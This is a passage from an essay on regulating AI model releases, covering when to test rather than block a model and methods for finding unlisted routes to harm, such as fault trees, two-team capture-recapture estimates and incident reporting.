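Blocking the model is the worst choice, even though the theory is credible and the possible harm enormous. The best choice is to release the model and test it at the same time, but only if the developer can withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers a computer needs to run it), people can keep using their copies, so it is best to test first. Someone who thinks one disaster killing 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths would also have more reason to wait.

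Lianos could reply that nobody can justify the figure of 20 per cent. That is often true, but the regulator may not need an exact figure. In this example, releasing the model without a test is better than blocking it as long as the chance of the higher risk is below about 44 per cent. People who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree that it is well below 44 per cent.

The objection is therefore strong against a rule that bans a model whenever someone presents a plausible theory of harm, but much weaker against a rule that requires the developer to answer the theory. Lianos cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who thinks precautions should be proportional to how plausible and how severe a threat is. To keep out theories that only waste time, a regulator could require anyone who presents one to describe the steps to harm, give some evidence for them and say what result would refute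 the theory. The regulator could also set a deadline for deciding whether the developer has to respond.

### Searching for unlisted routes

To search for new routes to harm, safety engineers can use event trees to work forwards from a fault to its possible consequences, or fault trees to work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. For the clinic software, working forwards from the coding agent leads quickly to faulty updates and outages. Working backwards from an injured patient suggests another route, in which an update mixes up two patients' records while the software keeps running. The theory about outages does not cover this route, and staged release would not stop it unless someone at the first few clinics noticed the mistake.

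Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that searches in both directions. Assessors work through a structured list rather than starting with familiar scenarios. The list covers what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors consider how these combine and look for harm from the system's incompetence as well as its skill. This makes it harder to overlook a whole category of harm, although the list may have gaps.

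Two independent searches can show roughly how many routes to harm are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 routes are also 60 per cent of all routes, the total is 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing.

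This estimate is probably too low, because teams with similar training tend to find and miss the same routes. Developers should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds, for example one of AI researchers and one of nurses and hospital administrators. The estimate also counts routes without measuring their danger, and one missing route could carry more risk than the other 24 combined.

Some routes are missing from the list even though people know about them. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Officials and companies followed formal procedures while important safety problems persisted. A better search method would not have solved this. People who know about a hazard need a way to report it to someone who has no reason to ignore it.

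Incident reports can reveal routes that nobody imagined and help check how complete the list is. If people report 40 minor incidents with a model and eight followed no listed route, the list missed 20 per cent of them. With so few reports, the true share could plausibly be between about 9 and 36 per cent. Minor incidents may also arise in different ways from catastrophes, so the figure is a sign of gaps in the list but cannot be used to estimate the catastrophic risk from unlisted routes.

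The reports can be misleading. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on worried that developers would publicise successes and leave out failures. Many reports establish that something happened without recording which tools or abilities the AI system used, and it can be hard to tell how much the system contributed. Public databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, typically do not record whether AI played a part.

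A regulator could improve the evidence by requiring developers to report near misses in a standard form and to state whether a listed theory had described each one. It could also decide in advance what a developer must do when no listed theory had. After a serious near miss of this kind, for instance, the developer might have to stop adding users until it had written a theory for the unlisted route to harm, tested it and searched for similar routes.
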